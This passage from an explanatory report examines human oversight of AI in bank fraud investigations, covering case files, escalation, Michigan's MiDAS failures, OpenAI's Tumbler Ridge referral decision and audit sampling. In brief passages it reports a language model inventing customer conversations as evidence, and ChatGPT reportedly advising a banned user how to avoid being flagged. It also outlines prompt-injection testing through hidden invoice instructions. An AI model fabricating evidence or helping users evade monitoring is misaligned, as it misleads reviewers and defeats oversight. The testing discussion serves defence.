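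A platform can avoid the problem by having an employee open each file before reporting it, but this takes time and exposes the employee to disturbing material. The police can also get a warrant before opening the file. The argument in *Reddick* and *Miller* would be weaker if a classifier or language model had flagged a new image, because no employee would ever have seen a copy of it.

*Wilson* probably makes little difference to bank investigations. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that customers have no Fourth Amendment protection for records their bank holds. The authorities can therefore read a suspicious activity report about the repair shop even if software did all the work.

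### What makes human involvement meaningful?

Laws that require "meaningful" human involvement rarely define it in detail. A workable definition is that the reviewer has the authority to change the decision, the information to judge it, enough time to review it before it takes effect, and the competence to understand both the case and the system. The ICO's draft criteria are similar.

Investigators need the authority to overrule a model in practice as well as on paper. The Dutch regulator's draft guidance of March 2025 required reviewers to have real power to overrule an algorithm and to use it when the case warrants it, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. An investigator who can agree with the model in one click but needs a manager's permission to disagree has little authority. A low rate of disagreement doesn't prove that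 investigators lack authority, because the model may usually be right.

**Information** means access to the facts behind the recommendation. The ICO wants reviewers to consider the relevant data and, in a later review, anything the customer provides. A reviewer who reads only the model's summary of the repair shop can't tell that the model invented a conversation with the owner.

The ICO expects the review to take place before the organisation applies the decision, while the reviewer can still change it. The reviewer also needs enough time to read the file. Someone who approves 200 cases in a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each, while the invented bank allowed 20 minutes for a case without a prepared summary.

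Competence includes knowing how the system tends to fail. Even an experienced fraud investigator may trust a sanctions match too much if they don't know that the software handles Turkish spellings of Arabic names badly.

Meeting all four conditions makes it possible for the reviewer to catch a mistake, but it does not guarantee a good decision, since even experts often approve a system's wrong answers. The bank therefore has to test whether its reviewers catch mistakes.

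The same UK Act sets a weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them, so even an unused opportunity would be enough to avoid that classification. If a bank applied this test, an investigator who never opened a file could count as involved just because the software had an "override" button.

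### Michigan's unemployment system

These conditions were missing at Michigan's unemployment agency. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which the agency introduced in October 2013, looked for discrepancies between what claimants and employers had reported. Until August 2015, it could also find claimants guilty of fraud without an employee making the decision.

In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court summarised the claimants' allegations about MiDAS. They alleged that the system spread the income employers reported for a quarter evenly over its weeks, so someone who earned wages in January, lost the job and honestly claimed benefits in March could appear to have hidden income. The system then sent a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account that the claimant no longer checked. If the claimant did not answer within ten days, it could automatically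 make a finding of fraud.

A claimant had to repay the benefits and could also owe a penalty of four times that amount, so a wrong finding over $2,000 could cost $10,000. The state collected some of the money by taking tax refunds and wages.

The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from this period:

| How the agency made the finding | Findings | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
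| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

These percentages imply about 34,000 wrong findings by computer alone and 9,900 with human involvement. The 44% error rate in the second group shows that involving a person was not enough to make the findings reliable. The difference doesn't prove that employees halved the error rate, because they may have handled different kinds of cases.

The computer-only findings meet none of the four conditions. For the other findings, "some human involvement" could describe anything from a proper investigation to a minor step, so the figures don't show which condition was missing. Information is a likely candidate. Fraud requires intent, and a mismatch in earnings records does not show whether someone lied or made a mistake, so even an employee with full authority and plenty of time would have needed to hear from the claimant.

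In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held that claimants could seek damages from the state for taking their property without due process. The state later agreed to pay $20 million to settle the case.

### When to involve a person anyway

The law requires banks to involve people in some decisions, and a bank may have good reasons to involve them in others. The most important considerations are how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo it, and how strong the evidence is.

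Whether a person must make a decision depends on how severe the action is, how long it lasts, whether the customer can correct a mistake, and what evidence supports it. Mistakenly freezing the repair shop's account for an hour is a nuisance, but a month-long freeze could ruin the business. A suspicion report may do the customer no visible harm, but he can't correct it. The evidence matters more than the model's confidence. If the six envelopes with the same return address are the only reason to suspect the shopkeeper, someone should examine them before the bank acts.

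The table compares the legal position with what these considerations suggest.

| Decision | Does the law require a person? | Suggested role for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Close an alert | Generally no express duty to review each one | Audit a random sample, and review cases with missing or unfamiliar evidence |
| Hold one payment | Possibly in the EU, if the effect is significant; in the UK, usually on request afterwards | Let software act first, then confirm or release the payment within hours |
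| Report a suspicion | No express duty to review each report in the US; in the EU, the compliance officer must send it | Decide before filing, because the customer can't correct the report |
| Freeze an account or stop benefits | Often in the EU, unless an exception applies; in the UK, usually on request afterwards | Decide first unless money is about to disappear |
| End an account | Yes in the EU from July 2027; in the UK, usually on request afterwards | Decide first, after looking for an innocent explanation |

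The gap between law and good practice is largest for closed alerts. The customer has no reason to object when the bank closes an alert, and data protection law gives nobody else a right to challenge it. If the shopkeeper is laundering money for a fraud ring, the ring's victims will never learn that a model cleared him. Regulators can punish a bank for the overall result, as they did Bank of America, but that penalty came years after the bank failed to investigate the activity.

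### The case against compulsory review

One objection to compulsory review is that it can delay protection. Stolen money can leave an account within seconds, and in the simulation of Brazil's instant payments, many suspicious transfers went through because nobody reviewed them in time.

Suppose a $4,000 payment has a 10% chance of being fraudulent, and the money will be gone before anyone can review it. The expected loss from letting it through is $400. If a two-hour hold costs an honest customer $20 in inconvenience, the expected cost of holding it is $18. Even at a 1% chance of fraud, the hold would be worthwhile, because it would cost about $20 and prevent an expected loss of $40. Requiring a person to approve every such hold in advance would therefore mostly benefit thieves, since the money would be gone before the approval came.

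Ending the account is less urgent, because once the bank has held the payment, it loses little by waiting a day for someone to examine the case. UK law similarly lets the police make some automated decisions without telling the person if this is necessary to protect an investigation, but someone must reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. A bank can't use that exemption, but it could likewise act quickly and then review promptly. In the EU, it would need a legal basis for any hold that significantly affects the customer, since the Uber decision treated temporary suspensions as significant.

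Another objection is that human review may not improve decisions. Suppose software proposes closing 1,000 accounts and is wrong about 50 of them. Reviewers save 30 of the honest customers' accounts but also keep 40 that launderers are using, so mistakes rise from 50 to 60. If a wrongful closure costs $3,000 and keeping a launderer's account costs $5,000, the review prevents $90,000 in harm but causes $200,000. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) notes that automated decisions can be quicker and more consistent than human ones, but warns that their errors can quickly affect many people.

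These figures are invented, but the objection is strong when reviewers see only what the software saw. A routine approval can also make a weak decision look sound. When the bank can undo a decision, a fast appeal to a competent reviewer may therefore do more good than a two-minute check beforehand.

An appeal helps only people who know there is a decision to appeal. Many of Michigan's claimants never saw the questionnaire, and a bank is not allowed to tell its customers that it has reported them. In such cases, a person has to review the decision before it takes effect.

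## How should a case be handed over and escalated?

A person who reviews a decision before it takes effect depends on the file they receive. By then the case may have passed through two pieces of software and several people, and each handoff can lose information.

### What goes missing

When a classifier sends an alert to a language model, it includes a score and perhaps the name of a rule. A score of 3% for the repair shop doesn't show whether the money orders or the wires raised it. A label can also narrow the search. If the alert is marked "possible structuring", the model may add up the deposits and never check who received the wires. If the bank doesn't pass on the alerts it closed earlier, the model can't distinguish a customer's third weak alert from the first.

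The model then gives the reviewer its findings, but often not the searches behind them. "No adverse news found" could mean that the model searched four databases under every spelling of the owner's name, or that its only search failed to load.

Doubts tend to disappear when a reviewer hands a case to a senior investigator. A reviewer who is 60% sure and one who is 95% sure both write "recommend filing". If the senior investigator then shortens the summary for a committee, they can easily cut phrases like "we could not confirm". The committee may also never hear, for example, that a branch manager thought the deposits under review were innocent.

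When the bank reports to an outside authority, neither side can see the other's records. The bank knows about the deposits, while the police may know that two of the forty buyers have complained about a scam. In the United States, the bank keeps the supporting documents and provides them on request, so it has to identify them in the narrative for the police to know what to ask for.

A customer with a right to appeal may not know what to say. A shop owner who reads that his shop "breached our terms" can't tell from that notice that his invoices would help. A reviewer at the bank who reads the original reasons before the customer's evidence may find it hard to judge the case afresh. Someone who took no part in the first decision should hear the appeal. The bank should also keep any suspicion report in a separate part of the file, so that nobody reveals it by accident.

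### What the case file should contain

A standard case file can prevent many of these losses. The table fills one in for the repair shop, with invented details.

| Entry | Repair shop |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Rule on money orders (more than $10,000 in 15 days). No earlier alerts. |
| Evidence, with sources | Forty money orders worth $26,000 in three weeks (deposit records). Buyers in twelve states (images of the money orders). Same return address on six envelopes (scans). Most of the money sent out within days (wire records). |
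| Evidence against suspicion | Years of ordinary card payments (account history). The owner has rented a storeroom for refurbished phones (branch manager, by phone; nobody has seen the lease). |
| Not checked | Serial numbers on the money orders. Whether the shop has a website. Who controls the accounts that received the wires. Nobody has asked the owner about the deposits. |
| Model and policy versions | Classifier 4.2, score 3%, review threshold 0.56%. Language model release of 10 January, prompt 17. Money-order guidance of 1 February. |
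| Proposed disposition | Language model: escalate. |
| Decisions and reasons | Reviewer, 6 March: escalate, because strangers would not normally share a return address. Branch manager, 6 March: no report, because the owner probably sells phones by mail. BSA officer, 9 March: no decision yet. Reviewer to compare serial numbers, look for a website and ask the owner for invoices by 16 March. |

The list of what nobody checked is the hardest entry to get right, because a model that didn't look for a website may also leave that omission off the list. Ordinary software can do this better by comparing the log of searches with a checklist the bank writes for each type of alert. If the checklist for money orders includes comparing serial numbers and the log shows no such comparison, the software adds it to the list. The software can't detect a missing check that isn't on the checklist.

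A case file can list "None found" under evidence against suspicion only if it also shows where someone looked. Otherwise, the reviewer can't tell whether anyone really searched.

The version numbers let the bank find other cases affected by an error. If prompt 17 made the model invent conversations with customers, for example, the bank can pull every file that used it. The entry should also record what the model was allowed to do. Gabani lists seven roles, including classifier, explanation generator, agent and escalation component. One model could fill several in a single case.

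People should add to the file without overwriting it. If the reviewer deletes an invented conversation from the model's draft, the file should keep both versions so that the bank can count how often this happens.

If completing the file by hand added five minutes to each of 4,000 alerts, it would cost the invented bank $25,000 a month. Software can fill in the trigger, versions and search log for every alert, and reviewers can write the rest only for cases they pass on. For 400 such cases, the cost would be $2,500 a month.

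Evidence on how people use these systems is limited. Only three of the 18 fraud and investigation sources in Gabani's survey include evidence from human users. Hospitals, where doctors hand over their patients at the end of each shift, offer a useful test of standard handoffs. The I-PASS study (Starmer and colleagues, 2014) trained junior doctors at nine hospitals to cover the same five points each time: how ill the patient is, a summary, what needs doing, what might go wrong, and a short restatement by the doctor taking over. Medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm to patients fell from 4.7 to 3.3. The conversations took about as long as before.

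The study compared the same hospitals before and after the change, without a control group, so other improvements may explain some of the drop. The programme also included training and observation, so a form alone might do less. Still, a bank could easily copy the restatement. Before deciding, the BSA officer would write one sentence on why the case was escalated and what is still unknown, and the reviewer would correct it if it was wrong.

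### When to escalate

A good file doesn't help if it stays with someone who can't resolve the case. The bank should set out in advance what sends a case to a more senior or specialised person:

- severity, such as a plan to freeze the shop's account
- conflicting evidence, such as invoices that match the deposits but tracking numbers that don't exist
- a new pattern, such as the first repair shop to receive money orders from strangers
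- missing data, such as wire records that won't load
- a vulnerable customer, such as an owner who seems to have been tricked into moving money for someone else
- disagreement between systems, which would have caught all six cases where the agent in Sharma's experiment wrongly overruled the classifier

Software can apply some of these escalation triggers as fixed rules. It can easily detect a freeze or a failed query, but a new pattern is harder to detect because a classifier may give unfamiliar activity a low score. The bank can measure how different a case is from any in its records, but it also has to let reviewers escalate a case because something looks odd.

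A system can also learn when to escalate, as Bachar and colleagues' moderation predictor does. This could save reviewers from checking easy cases. But the predictor relies on signs of the model's uncertainty, so it would probably miss cases where the model is confident only because it lacks the evidence against its answer. A bank should therefore use such a predictor in addition to the fixed conditions.

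Escalating too many alerts would defeat the purpose of the triggers. If each of the six applied to 10% of alerts, independently of the others, 47% of alerts would meet at least one, or nearly 1,900 of the invented bank's 4,000. At 2% each, the total would be about 11%, or 460 alerts. The bank should count how often each trigger applies before relying on it, and tighten any that mostly escalate routine cases.

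Each escalation also needs a named recipient. If it goes to a shared inbox, everyone may assume that someone else is dealing with the shop, so the file should name one officer and a deputy to cover absences.

The recipient needs a deadline and the power to act. In the shop's case, the officer needs to be able to hold a wire, order more searches or file a report without asking the team that manages the customer. Without such power, an escalation is only a warning that managers can ignore, as Bank of America's managers did when validation reports repeatedly showed suspicious activity below the bank's threshold. If the officer misses the deadline, the case should move up to the officer's manager.

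Nobody should close a case just because the queue is full. A closed case looks the same in the records whether someone cleared it or ran out of time, so the records no longer show the backlog. Instant payments are an exception because the bank must release or refuse the money by a deadline. Even then, the bank should record in the file that time ran out, and still investigate the account.

A growing queue gives the bank some warning before cases start to miss their deadlines. Suppose senior investigators can decide 20 cases a day but receive 25, and each case is due within ten working days. The backlog grows by five a day, so after 40 working days it reaches 200, which is ten days of work, and new cases will miss the deadline from then on. If someone is responsible for watching the queue, the bank has about two months to add investigators or find out why so many cases are arriving.

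### The Tumbler Ridge account

Firms rarely publish their escalation decisions. In one case that became public, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user in June 2025 without telling the police. On 10 February 2026 the user, Jesse Van Rootselaar, shot dead eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the local secondary school, and then killed herself (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*).

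OpenAI's vice president of global policy described how the company handled a user's account in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether it broke OpenAI's rules and whether to refer it to the police. They banned it, but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that a referral required.

The system had flagged the account for "furtherance of violent activities", according to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the user had described scenes of gun violence and that about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police. Mother Jones later reported that she had discussed attacking a famous real mall, according to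 Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*.

The parties dispute who made the final decision. Victims' lawyers allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that the global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, denies that the head of that team was involved or that public relations played any part (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). Kwon says the investigators and the legal department report to him. No court has ruled on these allegations. A file that recorded each person's decision and reasons at the time would help settle them.

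OpenAI's lawyers also say none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). The provincial government and the school district put the full record at over 29,000 messages, so the two sides may be counting differently. A threat can be credible before the person names the place they will attack.

The ban removed the account but did not pass the case to anyone who could check on the user. She opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after her name became public. Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT then advised her on how to avoid being flagged again.

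OpenAI has since changed its referral rules. O'Leary's letter says that mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases, and that the criteria allow referral even when a user never mentions a target, means or time. Under these rules, OpenAI would have referred the account. The company also promised to give Canadian police a direct contact, improve its detection of banned users who return, and regularly check the thresholds in its automated systems.

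The wording of the public standard changed too. An earlier statement quoted by Futurism said that OpenAI "may refer" a case involving an imminent threat of serious physical harm. *Our commitment to community safety* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the company notifies the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Before OpenAI notifies the police, reviewers escalate the more serious cases for a deeper investigation, which rates the risk against structured criteria.

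The letter says that OpenAI began refining its criteria with experts "several months ago", so some of the looser rules may have been in place before the shooting. The company did not promise to apply its new standards to cases it had already flagged until March 2026, according to CityNews' *Eby says OpenAI's Altman will apologize to Tumbler Ridge, B.C* (2026). A firm that lowers its threshold should promptly reopen the cases that fell just short of the old one, and it can find them quickly if each file records the policy version.

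### How certain should a firm be before it calls the police?

OpenAI argues for a high standard because most people who write about violence are not planning any. A company spokesperson, quoted by The Verge and relayed by CGTN (2026), warned that overly broad referrals could have unintended consequences. The company also weighs the distress that needless police involvement can cause, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI employees warned about Canada shooting suspect months ago*. Futurism raised the danger of swatting, in which someone could pose as another person and type threats into ChatGPT to send armed police to that person's home. People in distress might also stop confiding in a chatbot if they thought it could lead to a police visit, although some might then talk to someone better able to help.

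British Columbia argues for a lower reporting threshold. The province claims in its lawsuit against OpenAI that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*). Premier David Eby wants a national threshold for all AI companies, with penalties for those that don't report, according to Castanet's *Solomon to meet OpenAI CEO Altman in wake of mass killings*. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people examining these safety systems are those who profit from them.

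The police also had information that OpenAI lacked. They had visited the shooter's home several times over mental health concerns and had once temporarily removed firearms, according to Israel National News. A message about gun violence looks more serious alongside that history, but nobody could assess the two together. Police can ask OpenAI for a user's data in an emergency, and OpenAI allows its staff to disclose it without legal process if they believe in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2026). However, police need to know about the account before they can make such a request.

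This supports a lower standard, but it doesn't prove that a call would have prevented the attack. The police already knew about the mental health concerns, and eight months passed between the ban and the shooting.

A lower standard for referring accounts to the police might mean reporting many more people who aren't planning an attack. As an invented example, suppose reviewers at a chatbot company examine 10,000 accounts a year for violent conversations, and ten of the users are planning an attack. Under a high standard, the company refers 50 accounts, including four of the ten. Under a lower one, it refers 1,000, including eight. With the lower standard, the company reports four more people who are planning an attack and 946 more who aren't, or about 237 for each additional person planning one.

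Whether that is acceptable depends on what the police do with a referral. If an officer spends two hours checking records before deciding whether to act, the extra 950 referrals take 1,900 hours, which seems worthwhile for a chance to stop four attacks. If the police send armed officers to someone's door after every referral, the harm could be considerable. A firm could therefore justify a lower standard if the police agree to check records first. OpenAI could use the direct contact it promised Canada to arrange this. A firm would have good reason to keep the standard high in countries where the police might use the same information to persecute people.

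Canada has not settled on a standard, and no official proceeding has yet established how OpenAI made its decision. British Columbia's privacy commissioner is investigating how ChatGPT used personal information in its responses, not why OpenAI didn't call the police, and the company has gone to court to challenge the commissioner's order for documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). A coroner's inquest will consider the role of AI, but the chief coroner announced it without a start date, according to Western Standard's *BC chief coroner announces independent inquest into Tumbler Ridge shooting*.

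In California, OpenAI has asked a federal judge to dismiss all 41 lawsuits, arguing that it had no duty to warn the police. One plaintiff, whose wife died at the school, compares the company to a psychotherapist, who in California must protect people a patient threatens. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed therapist, according to McIntyre.

More of the evidence is likely to become public. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the judge rejected most of OpenAI's request for secrecy, noting that no Canadian authority had formally asked for it. She ordered the parties to file the complaints with almost no redactions by 8 December and to propose afterwards which parts of the full chat records should stay hidden.

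## How can an organisation check the whole process, and who answers for it?

A case file shows how the bank reached one decision. To find out how often its decisions are wrong, the bank has to check a sample of them, including alerts that nobody opened. Someone also needs the power to act on the results.

### Auditing the closed alerts

The invented bank's software closes 5,000 alerts a month, and the bank believes that at most 20 of them (0.4%) should have led to a report. The bank can test this by having auditors review a random sample of closed alerts as if they were new.

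If a share r of the closed alerts are misses, the chance that n randomly chosen ones include no miss is

(1 − r)^n, or approximately e^(−r × n).

This falls to 5% when r × n is about 3. So if the auditors review n alerts and find no miss, the bank can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 3/n. To show that the rate is below 0.4%, the bank needs 3 / 0.004 = 750 reviews with no misses. At $25 each, these cost $18,750, or 15% of the $125,000 a month that automatic closure saves.

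This test is hard to pass because, even if the true rate were only 0.1%, the auditors would find at least one miss in more than half of all samples of 750. The table shows how the 95% upper limit rises when they find misses.

| Misses found | Upper limit after 750 reviews | Same limit as a number of the 5,000 closed alerts | Reviews needed to support 0.4% | Cost of those reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
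| 0 | 0.40% | 20 | 750 | $18,750 |
| 1 | 0.63% | 32 | 1,190 | $29,750 |
| 2 | 0.84% | 42 | 1,580 | $39,500 |
| 3 | 1.03% | 52 | 1,940 | $48,500 |

The bank has to choose the sample size before it sees any results. Suppose it plans 750 reviews but extends the sample to 1,190 whenever it finds exactly one miss. If the true miss rate were 0.4%, it would then pass about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%, and further extensions would raise that chance more.

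One miss in 750 doesn't prove that the rate is too high, since the best estimate is only 0.13%. But the bank should reopen the case and find out why the software closed it. If the case involved a repair shop with money orders from strangers, someone should search the other closed alerts for the same pattern. The bank can't include misses from that search in its estimate, because it didn't choose those alerts at random.

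Auditors make mistakes too. If they notice only 90% of misses, the bank needs about 830 clean reviews instead of 750. If they notice 70%, which is plausible when misses are this rare, it needs about 1,070, at a cost of $26,800. If they wrongly flag 1% of harmless alerts as misses, a sample of 750 will produce seven or eight false misses, compared with about three real ones if the true rate is 0.4%. A second person should therefore confirm each miss before the bank counts it.

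A larger sample won't help if the auditors look only at the records the software used. If the evidence against the shopkeeper is on the envelopes and nobody opens the scans, the auditors will clear him as well. At least some audits should start from the original records, even though those audits will cost more than $25 each.

The bank could spread the work over a year by auditing 63 closed alerts a month for about $1,600. But it would have to assume the miss rate stayed the same all year. If a new fraud ring started in October, only about 190 of the year's audits could include its alerts.

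### What other checks can show

The closed alerts most likely to deserve action are usually those just below the threshold, so reviewing some of them is a quick way to check whether the threshold is too high. At the invented bank's costs, an alert is worth reviewing if it has more than a 0.56% chance of deserving action. If auditors review 500 alerts from just below the threshold and confirm that ten deserved action, the miss rate there is about 2%, and the bank should lower the threshold. This check can't detect a new scheme that the classifier scores near zero, so it doesn't replace the random sample. It also depends on managers accepting the result, and Bank of America's managers did not accept such results for years.

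A blind second review, in which neither reviewer knows what the other decided, measures consistency and can give a rough estimate of what both reviewers missed. Suppose two people read the same 1,000 alerts. The first finds 40 that deserve a report and the second finds 36, with 32 on both lists. The second reviewer therefore found 80% of the first reviewer's 40. If the second reviewer also found 80% of all the alerts that deserve a report, the total is 36 / 0.8 = 45. Together they found 44, which suggests that both missed one. The number missed is probably higher, because a case that is hard for one reviewer is often hard for the other.

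Many organisations track the override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers reject. Suppose a model makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. One team rejects exactly those 50. Another rejects 50 good recommendations and accepts every bad one. Both teams have an override rate of 5%, but the first ends up with no errors and the second with 100. A rate of 30% is just as hard to interpret, because the model may be poor or the reviewers may distrust it. To interpret the rate, the organisation has to check samples of both the rejected and the accepted recommendations. Sudden changes are more informative. If the rate drops from 6% to 1% in the week after managers raise the daily quota, reviewers have probably stopped checking.

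Appeals reveal some wrongful restrictions. If the bank closes 1,000 accounts, 100 customers appeal and 40 win, it has found 40 mistakes. It can't conclude that 40% of the closures were wrong, or that only 4% were, because it doesn't know how many of the 900 customers who didn't appeal were also wrongly restricted. If few appeals succeed, that may also be because the people who hear them defer to the first decision. Customers also won't appeal when the bank misses a case or files a report they don't know about.

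Checking results by customer group can reveal problems that don't show up in an average. If the bank freezes 2% of accounts in one group and 1% in another, it needs to know how many freezes in each group were mistakes before it can tell whether the difference is unfair. This is difficult for small groups. If a clean audit of 750 alerts includes only 30 from one group, the upper limit for that group is 10%. Lowering that limit to 0.4% for each of ten groups would take 7,500 clean reviews, more than the number of alerts the software closes in a month.

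### Testing again after a change

An audit covers only the version of the system that closed the alerts. If the bank changes the classifier, the language model or the prompt, its 750 clean reviews may no longer apply. In June 2026, members of the AI Consortium, a group of industry and academic experts, recommended testing both the whole system and its parts because suppliers can update models independently (Bank of England, *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). The minutes record members' views, not Bank of England policy. In February, members had complained that vendors often change their products at short notice (Bank of England, *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026).

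To test a change, the bank can run the old and new versions on the same past cases. Suppose that, of 400 cases that deserved a report, the old version misses 20 and the new one misses 24. The new version may have caught 11 of the old misses and missed 15 cases that the old version caught, in which case the results differ on 26 cases even though the totals differ by only four. Someone should read those 15 to see whether they have anything in common. Past cases can't include schemes that nobody has seen yet, so the bank should also run the new version in the background on current alerts before relying on it.

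If a fault gets through anyway, the bank needs a plan. One of the consortium's workshops proposed four steps, which could work like this if prompt 17 makes the model invent conversations with customers:

1. Identify the type of failure, which here is false evidence.
2. Find a signal that reveals it, such as a draft that mentions a call when the bank's phone log has none.
3. Decide on the minimum evidence needed to diagnose it, such as the prompt version, the draft and the phone log.
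4. Apply a control prepared in advance, such as blocking reports based on prompt 17 and going back to prompt 16.

Switching the model off can also cause problems. Some consortium members worried that a kill switch for a faulty system could also block payments. At the invented bank, reviews cost $16 each with the model's files and $25 without them, so reviewers would have 56% more work without the model. A bank that has cut its staff to match the lower workload might hesitate to switch the model off.

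### Five questions before going live

Gabani lists five things an organisation should know before it relies on a language model in live work: the latency budget, the cost per decision, what each output triggers, whether the model's explanations are sound, and how the model behaves under attack. By this standard, a system without most of that evidence is still a prototype. For example, the credit-card agent FAA came with data on 500 investigations but not on latency, dollar cost, calibration, thresholds or attacks.

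Suppose the invented bank wants an agent to prepare files on 300 money-order alerts a month, including the repair shop's. A reviewer would still decide each case.

The agent takes ten minutes per alert. That is fast enough for a report due in 30 days, but the shop's money leaves by wire within days, so the bank wants each file within four hours. If 100 alerts arrive in one morning and the agent handles them one at a time, the last file will not be ready for nearly 17 hours. The bank would need to run at least five copies of the agent at once.

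Each file saves $9 of reviewer time. If the agent used 1.7 million tokens per case, the average for GPT-6 Astra in AMLBench, at an invented price of $3 per million, each file would cost $5.10. The bank would then save $3.90 per alert, or $1,170 a month, and one extra $5,000 miss every four months would cancel that saving. A case that used 7.1 million tokens would cost $21.30, more than twice the $9 saved in reviewer time.

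The bank also has to write down what each output triggers. For example, a reviewer reads the file whether the agent recommends dismissal or escalation, and a file with a failed search goes back to the agent. The agent can never hold a wire or close an alert. Gabani places calibration under this question because a threshold is only as reliable as the probabilities it uses. If the bank later wanted to act on the agent's dismissals without review, it would first need to know how often they are wrong. At 200 dismissals a month, collecting 750 clean reviews would take almost four months.

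To test the explanations, the bank could add one false statement, such as a mention of a call to the owner that never happened, to each of 100 past files and count how many the software and the reviewers catch. It should test the two separately. If the software catches 60 and reviewers catch half the rest, 20 false statements would still get through.

For the last question, testers could hide instructions in invoices, plant a misleading past case where the agent will find it, and try to make the agent reveal another customer's report. If 300 attempts of one kind all fail, the bank can be 95% confident that such attempts succeed less than 1% of the time. That figure doesn't cover tricks the testers didn't think of, which a fraud ring will keep looking for.

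The checklist omits the effect on people, which Gabani wants organisations to report separately. The bank would need to compare reviewers' accuracy with and without the agent's files, and the number of honest shopkeepers it restricts in each case.

Better evidence is starting to appear. In July 2026, Gabani found a few newer papers not counted in the survey. One reported both calibration and cost for a system that routes queries between models, and another set a 20-second limit for preparing documents in payment disputes. Neither paper tested a bank's investigation of alerts.

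### Should a person check every case?

In 2026, banks and their supervisors disagreed about how much they could rely on a "human in the loop", a person who checks or approves what an AI system does. The debate began with three meetings that the Bank of England held with banks and insurers in late 2025. Several participants said they could not sustain their usual way of validating models as generative AI spread, according to the Bank's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026). Validators traditionally try to understand how a model turns inputs into outputs, which is feasible for a scorecard with ten inputs but not for a language model that reads a whole case file. The participants also said that AI agents cast doubt on the idea of a human in the loop, and several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what the whole system can do.

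*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, reports that executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, think it is not enough for people to check individual outputs. They want firms to assign responsibility for the entire process, as firms did before generative AI.

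Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told a conference in June that it is probably unrealistic to expect a person to oversee everything an agent does (FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*). A person could still oversee some of it. An agent might run 50 queries on the repair shop, and it would be absurd to have a person approve each one, but the bank could still have a person decide whether to report the owner.

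The FSB's guidance supports human approval for some actions. Its June draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), set out 12 non-binding practices and tied the amount of human oversight to a system's importance, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* read the draft as a response to the limits of human review at scale. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the final version, published on 15 October, calls more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses and asks firms to set clear triggers for when an agent must seek approval. In the repair shop case, the agent could be required to seek approval before freezing the account or filing a report.

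The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms treat AI agents as "synthetic employees". It now warns that agents don't reason like people and that their behaviour can change when they receive new tools or prompts (PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026)). A manager can reasonably trust an analyst who has handled a hundred similar cases well, but the same record is weaker evidence for an agent if someone has since changed its prompt.

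British regulators have mostly left firms to find the right balance. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) plans no rules specific to AI, and its chief executive has argued that the technology changes too quickly for fixed rules, according to Insurance Business' *Generative AI poses governance dilemma for financial services, new report warns*. It relies instead on the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to seek good outcomes for retail customers, and on a regime that makes named senior managers answerable for parts of the business. The Bank of England intends to build on its 2023 principles for managing model risk, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026).

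The officials are right that checking outputs isn't enough. If reviewers see only the alerts above the threshold, they can't discover that it is too high. They also can't tell how often the model's files are wrong if they read nothing else. At the consortium's February meeting, one member warned that errors might become so hard to detect that firms would have to monitor a system's individual components in real time instead of its outputs. In June, members suggested more use of wargaming, in which staff act out a crisis or an attack. At the invented bank, staff could play a fraud ring that has learned of the $10,000 rule for money orders and keeps every shop's deposits at $9,900.

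But process checks do little to protect individual customers. Suppose software proposes closing 400 accounts a month, and eight of the closures would be wrong. If the bank audits 15% of the closures afterwards, it will find about one of the eight, and that customer will already have lost the account. If reviewers check every closure beforehand and catch 60% of the mistakes, they will prevent about five. They may also wrongly keep some launderers' accounts open, so the bank has to count both kinds of error.

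Checking the process also depends on people deciding cases. If staff stopped reviewing cases, the bank would soon have only old answers to test against and fewer staff who could produce new ones.

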